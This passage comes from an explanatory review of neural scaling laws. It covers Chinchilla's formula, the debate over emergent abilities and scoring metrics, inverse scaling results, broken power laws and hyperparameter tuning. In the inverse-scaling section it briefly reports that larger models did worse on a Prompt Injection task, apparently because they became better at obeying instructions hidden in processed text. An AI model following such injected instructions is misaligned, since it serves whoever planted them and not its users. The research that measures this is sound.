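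Developers can use the corrected formula to plan a model that departs from its recommended ratio of tokens to parameters, trading more compute in training for less in use. Suppose they want to match Chinchilla's loss with half as many parameters, 35 billion. They need about 3.6 trillion training tokens, or 104 per parameter, and about 30 per cent more training compute. Each token the model processes in use then takes about 70 billion fewer operations, at two operations per parameter. These savings equal the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens.

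This differs from changing an assumption after a failed prediction, because the law's prediction stays the same. If training at 100 tokens per parameter gave a clearly lower loss than training at 20, with the same budget and the same text, that would still refute the recommended ratio. Xu and colleagues also report that developers still often train their largest models near the compute-optimal ratio, where the training budget is the main cost.

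Heavily trained small models also test the formula, because they are far from most of the runs used to fit it. The formula assumes that size and data have separate effects, so that more text lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. According to *The week of Aug 10* (2026), a digest of new research, this assumption causes errors where text is scarce or training goes far past the usual ratio. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula in which size and data interact, as they did in the 2020 law, and reports lower errors than Chinchilla's in most comparisons. In one comparison, its error on the models furthest from those used for fitting was about a sixth as large, though in another the two errors were nearly equal. If later runs confirm the improvement, the 2022 formula will need correcting for small models with very long training, even if its recommended ratio holds.

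## 2022 to 2025: sudden jumps in ability and the choice of metric

Corrections to the first scaling laws improved forecasts of loss, but a developer who knows a model's loss still does not know which tasks it can do. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than guessing and larger ones suddenly did much better. Loss had fallen smoothly over the same range of sizes, so the loss curve gave no warning of the jumps. A year later, three researchers at Stanford University argued that many of the jumps came from how the answers were scored.

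### Abilities that small models seemed to lack

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and conclude that such abilities cannot be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, with the rise at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than chance, while models with 70 to 280 billion did far better.

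The size at which an ability appears can vary between models. On 14 of the more than 200 tasks in the BIG-Bench test collection, Google's later PaLM model beat chance with 62 billion parameters, although LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion had not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in network design as possible reasons.

GPT-3 failed Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that the cause might be the network's design or its training objective, and proposed a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without that change, so this auxiliary hypothesis was mistaken. Anyone who had predicted that a larger model would succeed would have been right, but could not have said how much larger it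 needed to be.

### How exact scoring turns a gradual gain into a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo start from the length of the answer. Researchers often mark arithmetic by exact match, which gives a point only if every token is right. Suppose an answer has k tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is then p^k. For an answer of ten tokens:

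| Chance of getting one token right (p) | Loss per token (nats) | Tokens right out of ten, on average | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1 per cent |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 8 | 10.7 per cent |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 9.5 | 59.9 per cent |

Raising p from 0.50 to 0.80 adds about 11 points to the exact-match score. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.95 adds 49 points, although p rises by only half as much. Since p is e^(−loss) and the score is e^(−k × loss), where k is the length of the answer, a smooth power law for loss determines the exact-match curve without a new adjustable constant.

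Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with p at 0.50 gets one answer in 1,024 completely right, so it has a 91 per cent chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions and appearing to lack the ability entirely. Large gaps between model sizes exaggerate the effect too. GPT-3's two largest versions had 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, and a gradual rise between them would look like a step.

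Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not independent. If a model with a per-token accuracy of 80 per cent got either all ten tokens right or all ten wrong, its exact-match score would also be 80 per cent.

The formula does not apply to multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single option. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the jumps there to a scoring rule that gives the model a point only if it assigns the right option the highest probability. With two options, raising the right one's probability from 0.30 to 0.45 gains nothing, while raising it from 0.45 to 0.55 gains the full point. This explains a jump on one question better than a jump in the average over a whole test. If questions differ in difficulty, models will cross the halfway mark on them at different sizes, and the average will rise gradually. A sudden rise requires models to cross that mark on many questions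 at about the same size.

### Tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on the four GPT-3 models then available through OpenAI, which had between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. The researchers predicted that

- a score that counts wrong tokens, and so gives partial credit, would improve smoothly with size;
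- a larger set of questions would show small models scoring above chance even on exact match;
- exact-match scores would fall roughly geometrically as answers got longer.

All three predictions held. The result for small models is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on changing the metric. Wei and colleagues had listed addition of four- and five-digit numbers as emerging at 175 billion parameters, but when tested on enough questions, even the smallest model beat chance at four-digit addition. The evidence that improvement is smooth is weaker. It rests on four data points, and the two largest models differ in size by a factor of 26, so there could still be a jump between those two sizes.

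For models they could not query, the team analysed published BIG-Bench results. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand appeared under just two of the 39 metrics, exact match and the multiple-choice rule. That share would be weaker evidence that the metrics caused the jumps if most tasks used those two metrics anyway. In a more direct test, the team rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. For a question with two possible answers, the Brier score is the squared gap between 1 and the probability the model gave to the right answer.

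"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also warns that some jumps could be due to chance, given at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. The paper puts the number of combinations at about a million. Its own figures multiply to about 88,000, which is still enough for some combinations to show a jump by luck.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) describes vision experiments that deliberately created jumps by changing the metric. A family of small networks that compress and rebuild photographs improved smoothly when measured by average error per image. When only images with an error below a cutoff were counted, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that classify handwritten characters also improved smoothly, but seemed to jump when credit required getting several images in a row right. The experiments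 show that a metric can produce a jump without any sudden change in the networks, but they don't show that metrics produced the jumps in language models.

The paper limits its conclusion to some previously claimed emergent abilities and explicitly leaves open the possibility that language models can have them. Schaeffer was less cautious when he told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

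### Whether the new metric is a rescue

Changing the metric restores the fit, so it is a rescue in the neutral sense. The loss law had not failed, but the rescue protects the broader claim that test scores rise predictably with scale.

For arithmetic, the metric explanation is a good rescue by the standards of both Lakatos and Schindler. Elementary probability gives a reason to expect the effect, and predictions about new data proved correct. A researcher could not have rescaled the axis to fit whatever result appeared, because the length of the answer determines the scale.

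The straightness of the line is in dispute, so it cannot be an independent reason to prefer a metric, but there are other reasons. A metric that distinguishes a near miss from nonsense gives more information per question. Statisticians also value that the Brier score gives a forecaster its best expected score for reporting the probabilities it actually holds.

That property is a drawback when the aim is to measure an ability. Suppose one model answers two-option questions by guessing, with 99 per cent confidence each time, and another gives both options 50 per cent. Neither knows any answers and each is right half the time, but the first has a Brier score of 0.49 and the second a better score of 0.25. Wei and colleagues found something similar in three multiple-choice tasks. As models grew, loss fell on both the right and the wrong options, because larger models gave less extreme probabilities.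 The two curves separated only at about the size where accuracy jumped. On those tasks, the smooth improvement among small models came at least partly from greater caution, and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones still seems to have appeared only in larger models.

Partial credit in arithmetic can also reward a model that hasn't learned to carry, since it can often get the last digit of a sum right by adding the last digits of the two numbers. Wei and colleagues also tried metrics that give partial credit for matching words, and the jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that two of these metrics, BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum, can themselves change abruptly when answers improve only slightly. BLEU, for example, can give zero to a perfect three-word answer because it is based on matching runs of four words.

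### Users need the whole answer

A ten-digit account number with nine correct digits is useless to the person who asked for it. For that person, the model in the table with p at 0.80 fails about nine times in ten, while the model with p at 0.95 succeeds more often than not, and exact match measures the difference that matters. Wei and colleagues make a similar point about unscrambling words, where they consider exact match the only sensible metric. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric may depend on what people want, and knew of no study of whether human judgements have such thresholds.

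Even a sharp jump in whole-answer accuracy can be predicted if p, the accuracy on each step, follows a known curve. The forecast will be less precise than the forecast of p, because exact match magnifies errors. On a ten-step task, an estimate of 0.95 for p, give or take 0.02, becomes a predicted score anywhere from 48 to 74 per cent. A developer who wants to know when a model will complete a dangerous ten-step task therefore needs both measures, the smooth one to make the forecast and the strict one to convert it into the chance of completing the whole task.

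Some jumps also appear under more than one metric. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the Stanford work fully ruled out emergence. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), continuous metrics smooth out some jumps, but in other cases training runs that differ only in their random starting values fall into two groups. If some runs acquire an ability and others do not, the average can rise gradually even though each run changes abruptly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes simultaneous jumps in several continuous measurements, including word length and vocabulary, which pass-or-fail scoring could not have caused. Whether this also happens in large models is an open question. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a claimed jump persists with other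 metrics and prompts and when easy and hard questions are scored separately, and looking for a change in the model's internal mechanism.

### Whether anything could refute the scaling hypothesis

*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (2024), by the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, distinguishes two versions of the scaling hypothesis. The weak version is that loss falls as a power law of compute. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider this easy to falsify but uninteresting, because people care about loss only for its supposed connection with ability. The strong version is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. They consider this important but unfalsifiable as it stands, because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when.

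The weak version is harder to falsify than they suggest. They describe a simple test of whether loss fits a power law, with an exponent between −0.1 and −0.35. Kaplan's exponent for compute was about −0.05, so taken literally the best-known law for language models already fails the test, though a defender would widen the range. They also mention a flattening of the loss as a possible refutation, but the 2022 formula has a floor and predicts some flattening.

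Defenders of a scaling law can also blame poor training when an experiment fails to find the law. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with 4 million to 268 million parameters and varied how many combinations of training settings they tried at each size. With 4 combinations they found no scaling law, and with 16 they could not estimate one reliably. With 64 the law was clearly visible, but their estimate of it was accurate only with 256. Someone who finds no law among small models may therefore not have tried enough settings. This defense can be tested, because the team estimates the best achievable loss at each size from the spread of results in a random search, without using the scaling curve.

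The weak version is also more interesting than Rushing and Gomez-Lavin claim. The same team relies on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data and reaching the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size and design. If so, researchers can use a forecast of a new model's loss to predict which existing models it will resemble, though the forecast is much less informative if that loss is lower than any before it.

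Their criticism of the strong version is more successful. Wei and colleagues came closest to answering it in advance when they listed dozens of BIG-Bench tasks on which no model yet beat chance and called them "prime candidates for future emergence". But they didn't say at what scale any of these abilities would emerge, and they added that some might never emerge, so no result could show the list to be wrong.

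Better advance predictions exist, but they support a different hypothesis. Given p and the answer length, the Stanford formula predicts a larger model's exact-match score, and the prediction can fail. But Rushing and Gomez-Lavin follow Schaeffer and colleagues in treating unpredictability as part of what "emergent" means. On that definition, an ability correctly forecast from smaller models was not emergent, so a successful forecast of this kind cannot confirm the strong version. It confirms that a particular score depends on loss in a stated way. Claims about single abilities are easier to refute, as the four-digit addition result shows.

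Rushing and Gomez-Lavin add that nobody has a good theory of what tests of AI ability measure. People's scores on different tests correlate in ways that suggest a common ability, but Rushing and Gomez-Lavin see no comparable reason to trust a language model's IQ score. They recommend that researchers use a wide range of metrics and register their predictions before running experiments.

### Predicting averages and predicting single tasks

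The most successful forecasts of test scores are forecasts of averages. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of text. They first predicted a model's loss from its compute, and then predicted its error rate on tests from its loss L:

error = e − b × exp(−gL),

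where e, b and g are fitted constants. The exact-match formula is the special case in which e and b are 1 and g is the length of the answer. Gadre and colleagues let the data set all three, which gives the formula more freedom and makes a good fit weaker evidence.

The main test used a model with 6.9 billion parameters that took 20 times as much compute as all the runs used in the fit. The table gives the gap between predicted and actual error rates, as a percentage of the actual rate.

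| Training text | ARC-Easy (school science) | LAMBADA (predicting a last word) | HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0 | 15.0 | 79.6 | 0.14 |
| RedPajama | 5.2 | 14.4 | 25.7 | 0.05 |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1 | 16.6 | 82.0 | 2.94 |

Averages are easier to predict because overestimates on some tasks offset underestimates on others. The smallest error, 0.05 per cent, also overstates the method's precision, since it rose to 10.64 per cent when Gadre and colleagues left a single model, with 1.4 billion parameters, out of the fit.

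Two choices by Gadre and colleagues affect how much their result shows about sudden jumps. First, they started with 46 tasks and kept the 17 on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance. This is a reasonable way to avoid noise, and because the rule uses only small models, they could not have used it to hide failures at 6.9 billion parameters. But it removes the tasks on which small models score near chance, where Wei and colleagues would expect a jump. Gadre and colleagues report that including such tasks, MMLU among them, does not invalidate their results. Second, their largest model is smaller than those at which Wei and colleagues saw MMLU scores rise sharply, so their experiments would have missed a jump there.

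When choosing their basic designs, they also excluded the models in one band of compute, which had done better than the trend. They suspected that these models had been adjusted more times during training and gave evidence for this, but did not add the number of adjustments to the law.

Lourie and colleagues reanalyzed the same 46 tasks and found smooth improvement on only 18. This is consistent with Gadre's result, because an average can be smooth when many of its components are not. Lourie and colleagues sorted the tasks by the shape of their curves and gave no numerical cut-off for a close fit, so another team might count somewhat more or fewer than 18.

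They also checked whether a task's scores follow the same curve when another team tests it. Ten tasks appeared both in Gadre's study and in a 2025 study by Magnusson and colleagues. They measured loss on the same web text for 200 saved versions of the Magnusson models, which had 20 million to 1 billion parameters. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell with Gadre's models but followed a clean scaling law with Magnusson's. Gadre's version offered fewer answer choices, and the studies also differed in network design, prompts and number of worked examples. MMLU scores improved in both studies, but the curves differed in shape and noise. Gadre's average over 17 tasks was predictable even though it included CommonsenseQA.

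Lourie and colleagues excluded another of the ten, a test of social reasoning called SIQA, because the software that Gadre's team had used for at least some experiments contained wrong answers for it, which the developers corrected in a later version. The exclusion is sound because anyone can check the answer key without looking at a scaling curve.

Results on a BIG-Bench task about computer science algorithms show how much the set-up can matter. Wei and colleagues list the task among the abilities that emerged only with PaLM, whose smallest version has 8 billion parameters. In Gadre's study, a model about 50 times smaller than that version beat chance on the task by at least 10 points. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) defines emergence as a property of a combination of model, task, metric and prompt. Under that definition, both findings can be correct,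 but a jump found with one prompt and metric is no reason to expect a jump with a different prompt or metric.

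## 2022 to 2026: results that worsen with scale, and curves with more terms

On some tasks, scores get worse as models grow even while their loss keeps falling, which researchers call inverse scaling. This leaves the scaling law for loss intact but contradicts the broader claim that lower loss brings higher scores. Some defenders of that claim expect the scores to recover in still larger models, and others have replaced the single power law with a curve that can bend. When the loss curve itself bends, many practitioners conclude that the run was badly tuned.

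### A contest for tasks that larger models do worse on

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to find tasks on which larger models do worse (*Inverse Scaling*, 2023). Each entrant submitted at least 300 questions with answers, an argument that the behaviour mattered, and a plot of how the GPT-3 models scored. To win a prize, an entry also had to show some inverse scaling on Anthropic and DeepMind models that entrants could not use. This prevented entrants from winning by exploiting the quirks of one model family.

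Swapping the answers in the key to a true/false quiz produces false inverse scaling, because models that know more then score worse. To rule this out, the Inverse Scaling Prize organisers had crowd workers answer at least 50 questions from each winning task. The workers agreed with the answer key at least 98 per cent of the time.

The contest drew 99 submissions over two rounds, and 11 won third prizes. No submission met the standard for a second or grand prize, mainly because entrants had not convincingly shown that the failure would cause harm in real use. The 11 winning submissions show that inverse scaling occurs in several model families, but they are weak evidence of how common it is, since the entrants were looking for it.

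McKenzie and colleagues sorted the winning tasks by four proposed causes:

- Memorised text overrides the instructions. When the prompt asks for a quotation ending in "heavy" and begins "Absence makes the heart grow", larger models tend to prefer "fonder".
- The model imitates mistakes that are common in its training text, such as errors of logic.
- An easier task resembles the real one. Larger models that have to say what a beagle is *not* tend to pick "dog".
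- The worked examples in the prompt are correct but misleading. In one task, every example of a good bet also happens to win, and larger models then judge the next bet by its outcome instead of its odds.

One winning task, Modus Tollens, also shows why it is important to check what a falling score measures. The model has to say whether a deduction is correct, and every deduction in the task is valid, so the right answer is always "Yes". A model that generally leans towards "Yes" scores 100 per cent, and one that leans towards "No" scores zero. In most model families, scores fell from near 100 per cent to near zero as the models grew, which may reflect a change in this leaning as much as a loss of reasoning.

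### Larger models and step-by-step reasoning

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM models on the winning tasks. The largest PaLM model was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the ten tasks that the contest scored by accuracy. For the last column, the prompt included one worked example with its reasoning written out (chain-of-thought prompting).

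| Task | Proposed cause | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion | 540 billion, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction (copy a sentence, errors included) | Memorised text | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | 98.1 |
| Memo Trap (end a famous quotation differently) | Memorised text | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | 82.5 |
| Redefine (use a symbol's new meaning) | Memorised text | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | 71.4 |
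| Modus Tollens (judge a valid deduction) | Imitation | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | 100.0 |
| Pattern Match Suppression (break a repeating pattern) | Easier task | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 52.2 |
| NeQA (answer a negated question) | Easier task | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | 89.0 |
| Sig Figs (round to significant figures) | Easier task | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | 32.5 |
| Into the Unknown (choose the useful new fact) | Easier task | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 83.4 |
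| Hindsight Neglect (judge a bet by its odds) | Misleading examples | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | 97.1 |
| Repetitive Algebra (solve a simple equation) | Misleading examples | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | 64.5 |

With the contest's own prompts, the average score fell from 53 per cent to 36 as models grew, then rose to 40 and 56. Wei and colleagues classify six of the eleven tasks as U-shaped, meaning that scores fell and then recovered. Scores kept falling on four others and rose throughout on Repetitive Algebra.

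The label "U-shaped" requires only some recovery from the lowest point, and on four of the six U-shaped tasks the largest model still scored below the smallest. The classification also involves judgement. The eleventh task, Prompt Injection, tests whether a model ignores instructions hidden in the text it is processing, and the contest scored it by loss. PaLM's loss went from 0.3 to 1.8, 2.2 and then 1.7, so it also improved at the last step, but Wei and colleagues classify it as inverse scaling.

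Chain-of-thought prompting changed more. Wei and colleagues also ran the same example without its reasoning, to separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the example. For the largest model, adding the reasoning raised scores on seven of the ten tasks, for example from 47.5 to 83.4 per cent on Into the Unknown. It made almost no difference on Resisting Correction and lowered scores from 79.3 to 64.5 per cent on Repetitive Algebra and from 72.8 to 32.5 per cent on Sig Figs.

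When models were prompted to reason step by step, scores that had fallen or dipped with size on four tasks now rose with it. Some of that change came from the small models, which are bad at step-by-step reasoning. The prompt lowered their scores, which made the trend look better. On Redefine, the 540-billion-parameter model scored 71.4 per cent with reasoning, almost exactly what the smallest model had scored without it.

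The prompting result supports the view that large models have abilities that a plain prompt does not bring out. It does not refute the original finding, which concerned plain prompts. Wei and colleagues accept this, noting that most users do not write worked examples.

### When "it will turn upward" is a risky prediction

PaLM's results suggest a way to rescue scaling laws from any falling score, by saying that the models are still too small. Wei and colleagues offer a mechanism that they call speculative. A small model can do neither the real task nor an easier one that resembles it, so it guesses. A medium-sized model can do the easier task and gives that task's answer, which is wrong for the real one. A large model can tell the two tasks apart. If so, scores should start near chance, fall below it as models grow, and later rise above it.

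Hindsight Neglect follows that pattern, with scores of 47, 20, 45 and 88 per cent on two-option questions. Wei and colleagues did not test the mechanism separately, and the proposed causes do not predict the reversals very well. If the mechanism were right, tasks with an easier lookalike should recover more often than tasks where memorised text is the problem, but in PaLM's results two of the four tasks in each group turned upward. Both tasks with misleading examples ended with high scores, which fits the mechanism, but two tasks are a small sample.

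The contest organisers also tested GPT-4, which they received after the contest closed. It did well on Into the Unknown, where PaLM had not recovered, but on Memo Trap, which counts as U-shaped for PaLM, it scored lower than every GPT-3 model. McKenzie and colleagues had no details of GPT-4's size or training and were unsure whether it belonged to the same series as its predecessors. A defender could use that doubt to discount the Memo Trap result, but would then have to discount the good result on Into the Unknown as well.

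"It will turn upward at larger scale" is a risky prediction only if it names the task, model family, prompt, size and score. A forecast that the largest PaLM model would beat the smallest on every task would have been risky, and it would have failed on seven of the ten tasks in the table. Without a size, the claim has no deadline, and a defender can answer each further fall in score by asking for a larger model. This is Feyerabend's objection to Lakatos, with the added expense of another training run each time the deadline is extended.

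McKenzie and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to predict the scale at which a given trend will reverse, so developers would have to set the scale by which it must reverse themselves, before the next training run.

A hypothesis that allows scores to turn upward at any time must also allow them to turn downward. On Prompt Injection, several model families improved until about 10^21 training operations and then got worse, probably because they had become better at following instructions, including the hidden ones. On Resisting Correction, the scores of Anthropic's largest model in the contest changed direction more than once during a single training run. If trends can reverse either way, rising scores among small models are also weaker evidence about large models than they seem.

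### Spending more compute on each answer

Since those experiments, developers have built models that write out long reasoning before they answer, which uses more compute per question. Researchers can now also plot accuracy against this test-time compute. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) introduces tasks on which accuracy falls as models use more of it. The paper grew out of a concern that current training may teach models to use extra reasoning in the wrong way. The earlier falls on Sig Figs and Repetitive Algebra had already suggested that reasoning can hurt, but those experiments compared some reasoning with none instead of measuring accuracy at several amounts of reasoning.

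The tasks were designed to produce the effect, so they show that it can happen but not how often. They are evidence against one simple rescue of inverse scaling, letting the model think longer. As with model size, a defender can reply that even longer reasoning would bring the score back up. This reply is much easier to check, because researchers can usually raise the reasoning limit on an existing model, whereas a larger model has to be trained. A claim that accuracy will recover with more reasoning should therefore include results at the highest limit the model allows.

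### A power law with breaks

Predicting a reversal still leaves the question of what curve to draw. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a formula made of several power laws joined smoothly, which they took from astrophysics. With one join, or break, it is

y = a + b x^(−c₀) × [1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁f).

Here y is the loss or error and x is the quantity that researchers scale, such as compute or training data. The constant a is the floor, b sets the height of the curve, and c₀ is the slope before the break on logarithmic axes. The break occurs at d, c₁ is the change in slope, and f sets how sharp the break is, with smaller values giving a sharper turn.

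When x is much smaller than d, the bracket is close to 1 and the formula reduces to an ordinary power law with a floor. When x is much larger than d, the bracket is close to (x/d)^(1/f). Raising that to the power −c₁f gives (x/d)^(−c₁), so the slope becomes c₀ + c₁. If c₀ is 0.1 and c₁ is 0.2, ten times more compute cuts the part of the loss above the floor by about 21 per cent before the break. After the break, it cuts that part by about 50 per cent. If c₁ is −0.3 instead, the slope changes sign after the break, and each tenfold increase in compute raises that part by about 58 per cent.

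A curve without breaks has three constants, and each break adds three more. Double descent needs nine constants because it has two breaks, one where the error starts to rise and one where it starts to fall again. A single power law cannot describe double descent, because a power law can only go in one direction.

Caballero and colleagues tested the broken law on another team's published scaling results. They fitted it to the smaller scales and checked how well it predicted held-out results at larger scales. They did the same with four simpler formulas, including a plain power law and one with a floor. The broken law had the smallest error on 69 per cent of 72 image-recognition cases and 75 per cent of 20 language cases. The next best formula was best on 14 per cent and 10 per cent.

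Forecast accuracy is better evidence than a close fit, because extra constants never worsen a fit but can easily spoil a forecast. On one test of recognising objects in photographs from 25 examples of each, the broken law's forecasts had a typical error of about 21 per cent, while the error of the simpler formulas was as low as 9 per cent. On a test with ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the broken law did better, with an error of under 1 per cent compared with about 14 per cent for the plain power law.

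Other examples in the paper are much weaker. One fits the six constants to published GPT-3 scores for seven model sizes and holds out the eighth and largest. Caballero and colleagues show tasks where seven points were enough, and add that many others were too noisy. Another example plots scores against the length of text a model can take in, with only four points, so at most three were available for the fit. If all six constants are free, infinitely many such curves pass through three points, and a good forecast of the fourth depends on which one the fitting program happened to return.

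### When extra breaks are a discovery

Caballero and colleagues state that with enough segments their formula can fit any smooth curve. They also think it fairly probable that something like it is the "true" form of scaling for many, perhaps all, neural networks. But if the number of breaks is unlimited, the claim that scaling follows a broken power law rules out almost nothing, so its truth would not be a discovery about neural networks. A more specific claim, such as that a task has one break at about a given scale with a given slope after it, does rule out other curves.

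The paper's method for choosing the number of breaks is a reasonable defence against overfitting, in which a formula fits the noise in its data and then forecasts badly. Researchers set aside the largest few scales in the fitting data, fit curves with different numbers of breaks to the rest, and keep the number that best predicts the points set aside. This serves a similar purpose to a penalty for extra constants, but it directly tests whether the curve can extrapolate. Researchers can also use the same procedure to choose which of the smallest scales to drop when an early sharp break makes them useless. Researchers should therefore report which points they dropped when they publish a curve, because leaving out points is itself a rescue.

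Even a correct formula cannot predict a sharp break. Caballero and colleagues trained small networks to add four-digit numbers on training sets of different sizes, averaging more than 1,000 runs at each size. The break came at about 415 training examples, but their forecasts were accurate only if the fit included runs with at least 720. In a simulation without noise, they still needed data from about 415 examples upwards. They conclude that there is currently no way to forecast past a sharp break that lies well beyond the data.

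A broken power law is mostly useful after a break has happened. If a new model falls off the old line, a researcher can add a break, and its three constants can usually fit that miss and two more. The break counts as a finding when later models fall where the new segment predicts, or when the same break appears at the same place in a model family that was not used to find it.

A theoretical reason for the extra constants also helps. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares methods of adjusting a network's parameters during training and fits the loss of each to

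L = a + bC^(−c) + eC^(−f),

where C is compute. This has five constants, though all the methods share the same floor a. The paper notes that a simplified mathematical model of training, analysed in 2024, also needs a form like this, so the second term is not there only to improve the fit. The formula is also less flexible than a general broken power law. If b and e are positive, the steeper term dominates at first and the shallower one later, so on logarithmic axes the loss above the floor can flatten but can never steepen or rise. A run that did either would count against it.

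Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, trained a network on many synthetic scaling curves to predict how a real curve continues and how uncertain that prediction is. They report better forecasts than earlier methods, especially from few data points. One fault they wanted to fix is that a broken power law predicts that loss will rise forever if its last segment rises, whereas real curves have usually come down again.

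Their solution builds the rescue into the forecast by assuming that upturns are temporary. The network is trained on invented curves, and every one that rises later comes down. Lee and colleagues also assume that a falling curve will not break again, because they consider such breaks too hard to predict. They defend both assumptions by appeal to experience, and both may be right on average for loss. But a correct forecast of recovery is weak evidence that curves tend to recover if the method could hardly have forecast anything else.

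### A bend in the loss and a badly tuned run

Many practitioners treat a bend in the loss curve as a sign that the run was badly tuned. They reason that there are many ways to spoil a training run and few ways to beat a well-run one, so a loss above the line is more likely to come from a mistake than from a change in the law. This is a sensible rule of thumb as long as there is some sign of bad tuning besides the bend, since a curve can also flatten because the loss is near its floor. A straight curve is not evidence of good tuning either. The 2020 loss curve was straight even though its small models were poorly tuned.

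In *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues ran an experiment that could contradict the rule. They studied how to train models when compute is plentiful but text is scarce, so they limited every model to the same 200 million tokens of web text. Developers with little text train on it repeatedly, and each pass is called an epoch. Following standard practice, the researchers trained models of four sizes, from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs for each.

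The 1.4-billion-parameter model still had a higher loss than the 600-million-parameter one, and increasing the size about tenfold never lowered the loss by as much as 0.1. A likely reason is overfitting, in which a network fits the details of its training text so closely that it predicts new text less well. This suggested that 1.4 billion parameters were too many for so little text.

The researchers then also tuned weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step and so discourages memorising. Developers usually leave it at 0.1, the value used for GPT-3. The best values turned out to be 0.8 for the smallest model, 1.6 for the next and 3.2 for the two largest, more than 30 times the usual setting. With these values and newly tuned learning rates and epochs, the loss fell with every increase in size and followed

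L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43,

with N in billions of parameters. The largest model had seven parameters for every token, 140 times the ratio that the Chinchilla law recommends.

The rule passed a real test here because the researchers chose the settings that gave each model the lowest loss on text it had not seen. That procedure does not force four models onto a power law or even make the largest one best. The change also had theoretical support, since Kim and colleagues cite work on simpler models predicting that the bump of double descent disappears when this kind of restraint is set to its best value. The standard recipe would have needed about twice as much text to match the retuned 1.4-billion-parameter model.

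The evidence for the power law is weaker. Its three constants come from four models, so only one data point is left to test its shape. The formula predicts a loss of about 3.47 at 1.4 billion parameters and 3.45 at twice that size. Kim and colleagues found that the estimated floor varied by up to 0.02 between repeated sets of runs, so one larger model could hardly confirm or refute the curve. They did fit similar laws at other amounts of text, up to 1.6 billion tokens. The exponent of 1.02 is also three times the 0.34 in the Chinchilla formula, so the power law that returned differs from the earlier one.

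The rule would have been refuted in this case if the 1.4-billion-parameter model had still done worse than the 600-million one after a thorough search that included weight decay. But it is hard to say when a search has been thorough. The first round of tuning did not remove the bend, and the rule survived because the team went on to tune weight decay. Had that failed too, a defender could have proposed another setting. The search that Kim and colleagues used also finds settings that are best only among nearby alternatives, so an untried combination might still have removed the bend. To make the rule refutable, a team has to list the settings and the number of runs before it starts, and accept the bend as real if it remains after those runs.

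In an earlier study of repeated text, Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) instead left most of the overfitted runs out of their fit. According to Kim and colleagues, the 2023 formula implied that more epochs always lower the loss. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged that some of their runs contradicted this. Leaving runs out preserved the formula but did not explain the failures or predict how to avoid them. The retuned experiment does not rescue the formula either, since its best runs still stopped at 8 or 16 epochs.

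Searches like this are practical with 200 million tokens. But a developer whose largest model has a higher loss than predicted usually cannot train it dozens more times with different settings, so bad tuning is easiest to blame, and hardest to check, at the largest scales. The closest available test is to find the suspected fault in smaller models, use them to work out how the best setting changes with size, and predict the loss the large model should reach when retrained.

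## 2024 to 2026: the reported slowdown and the addition of new kinds of scaling

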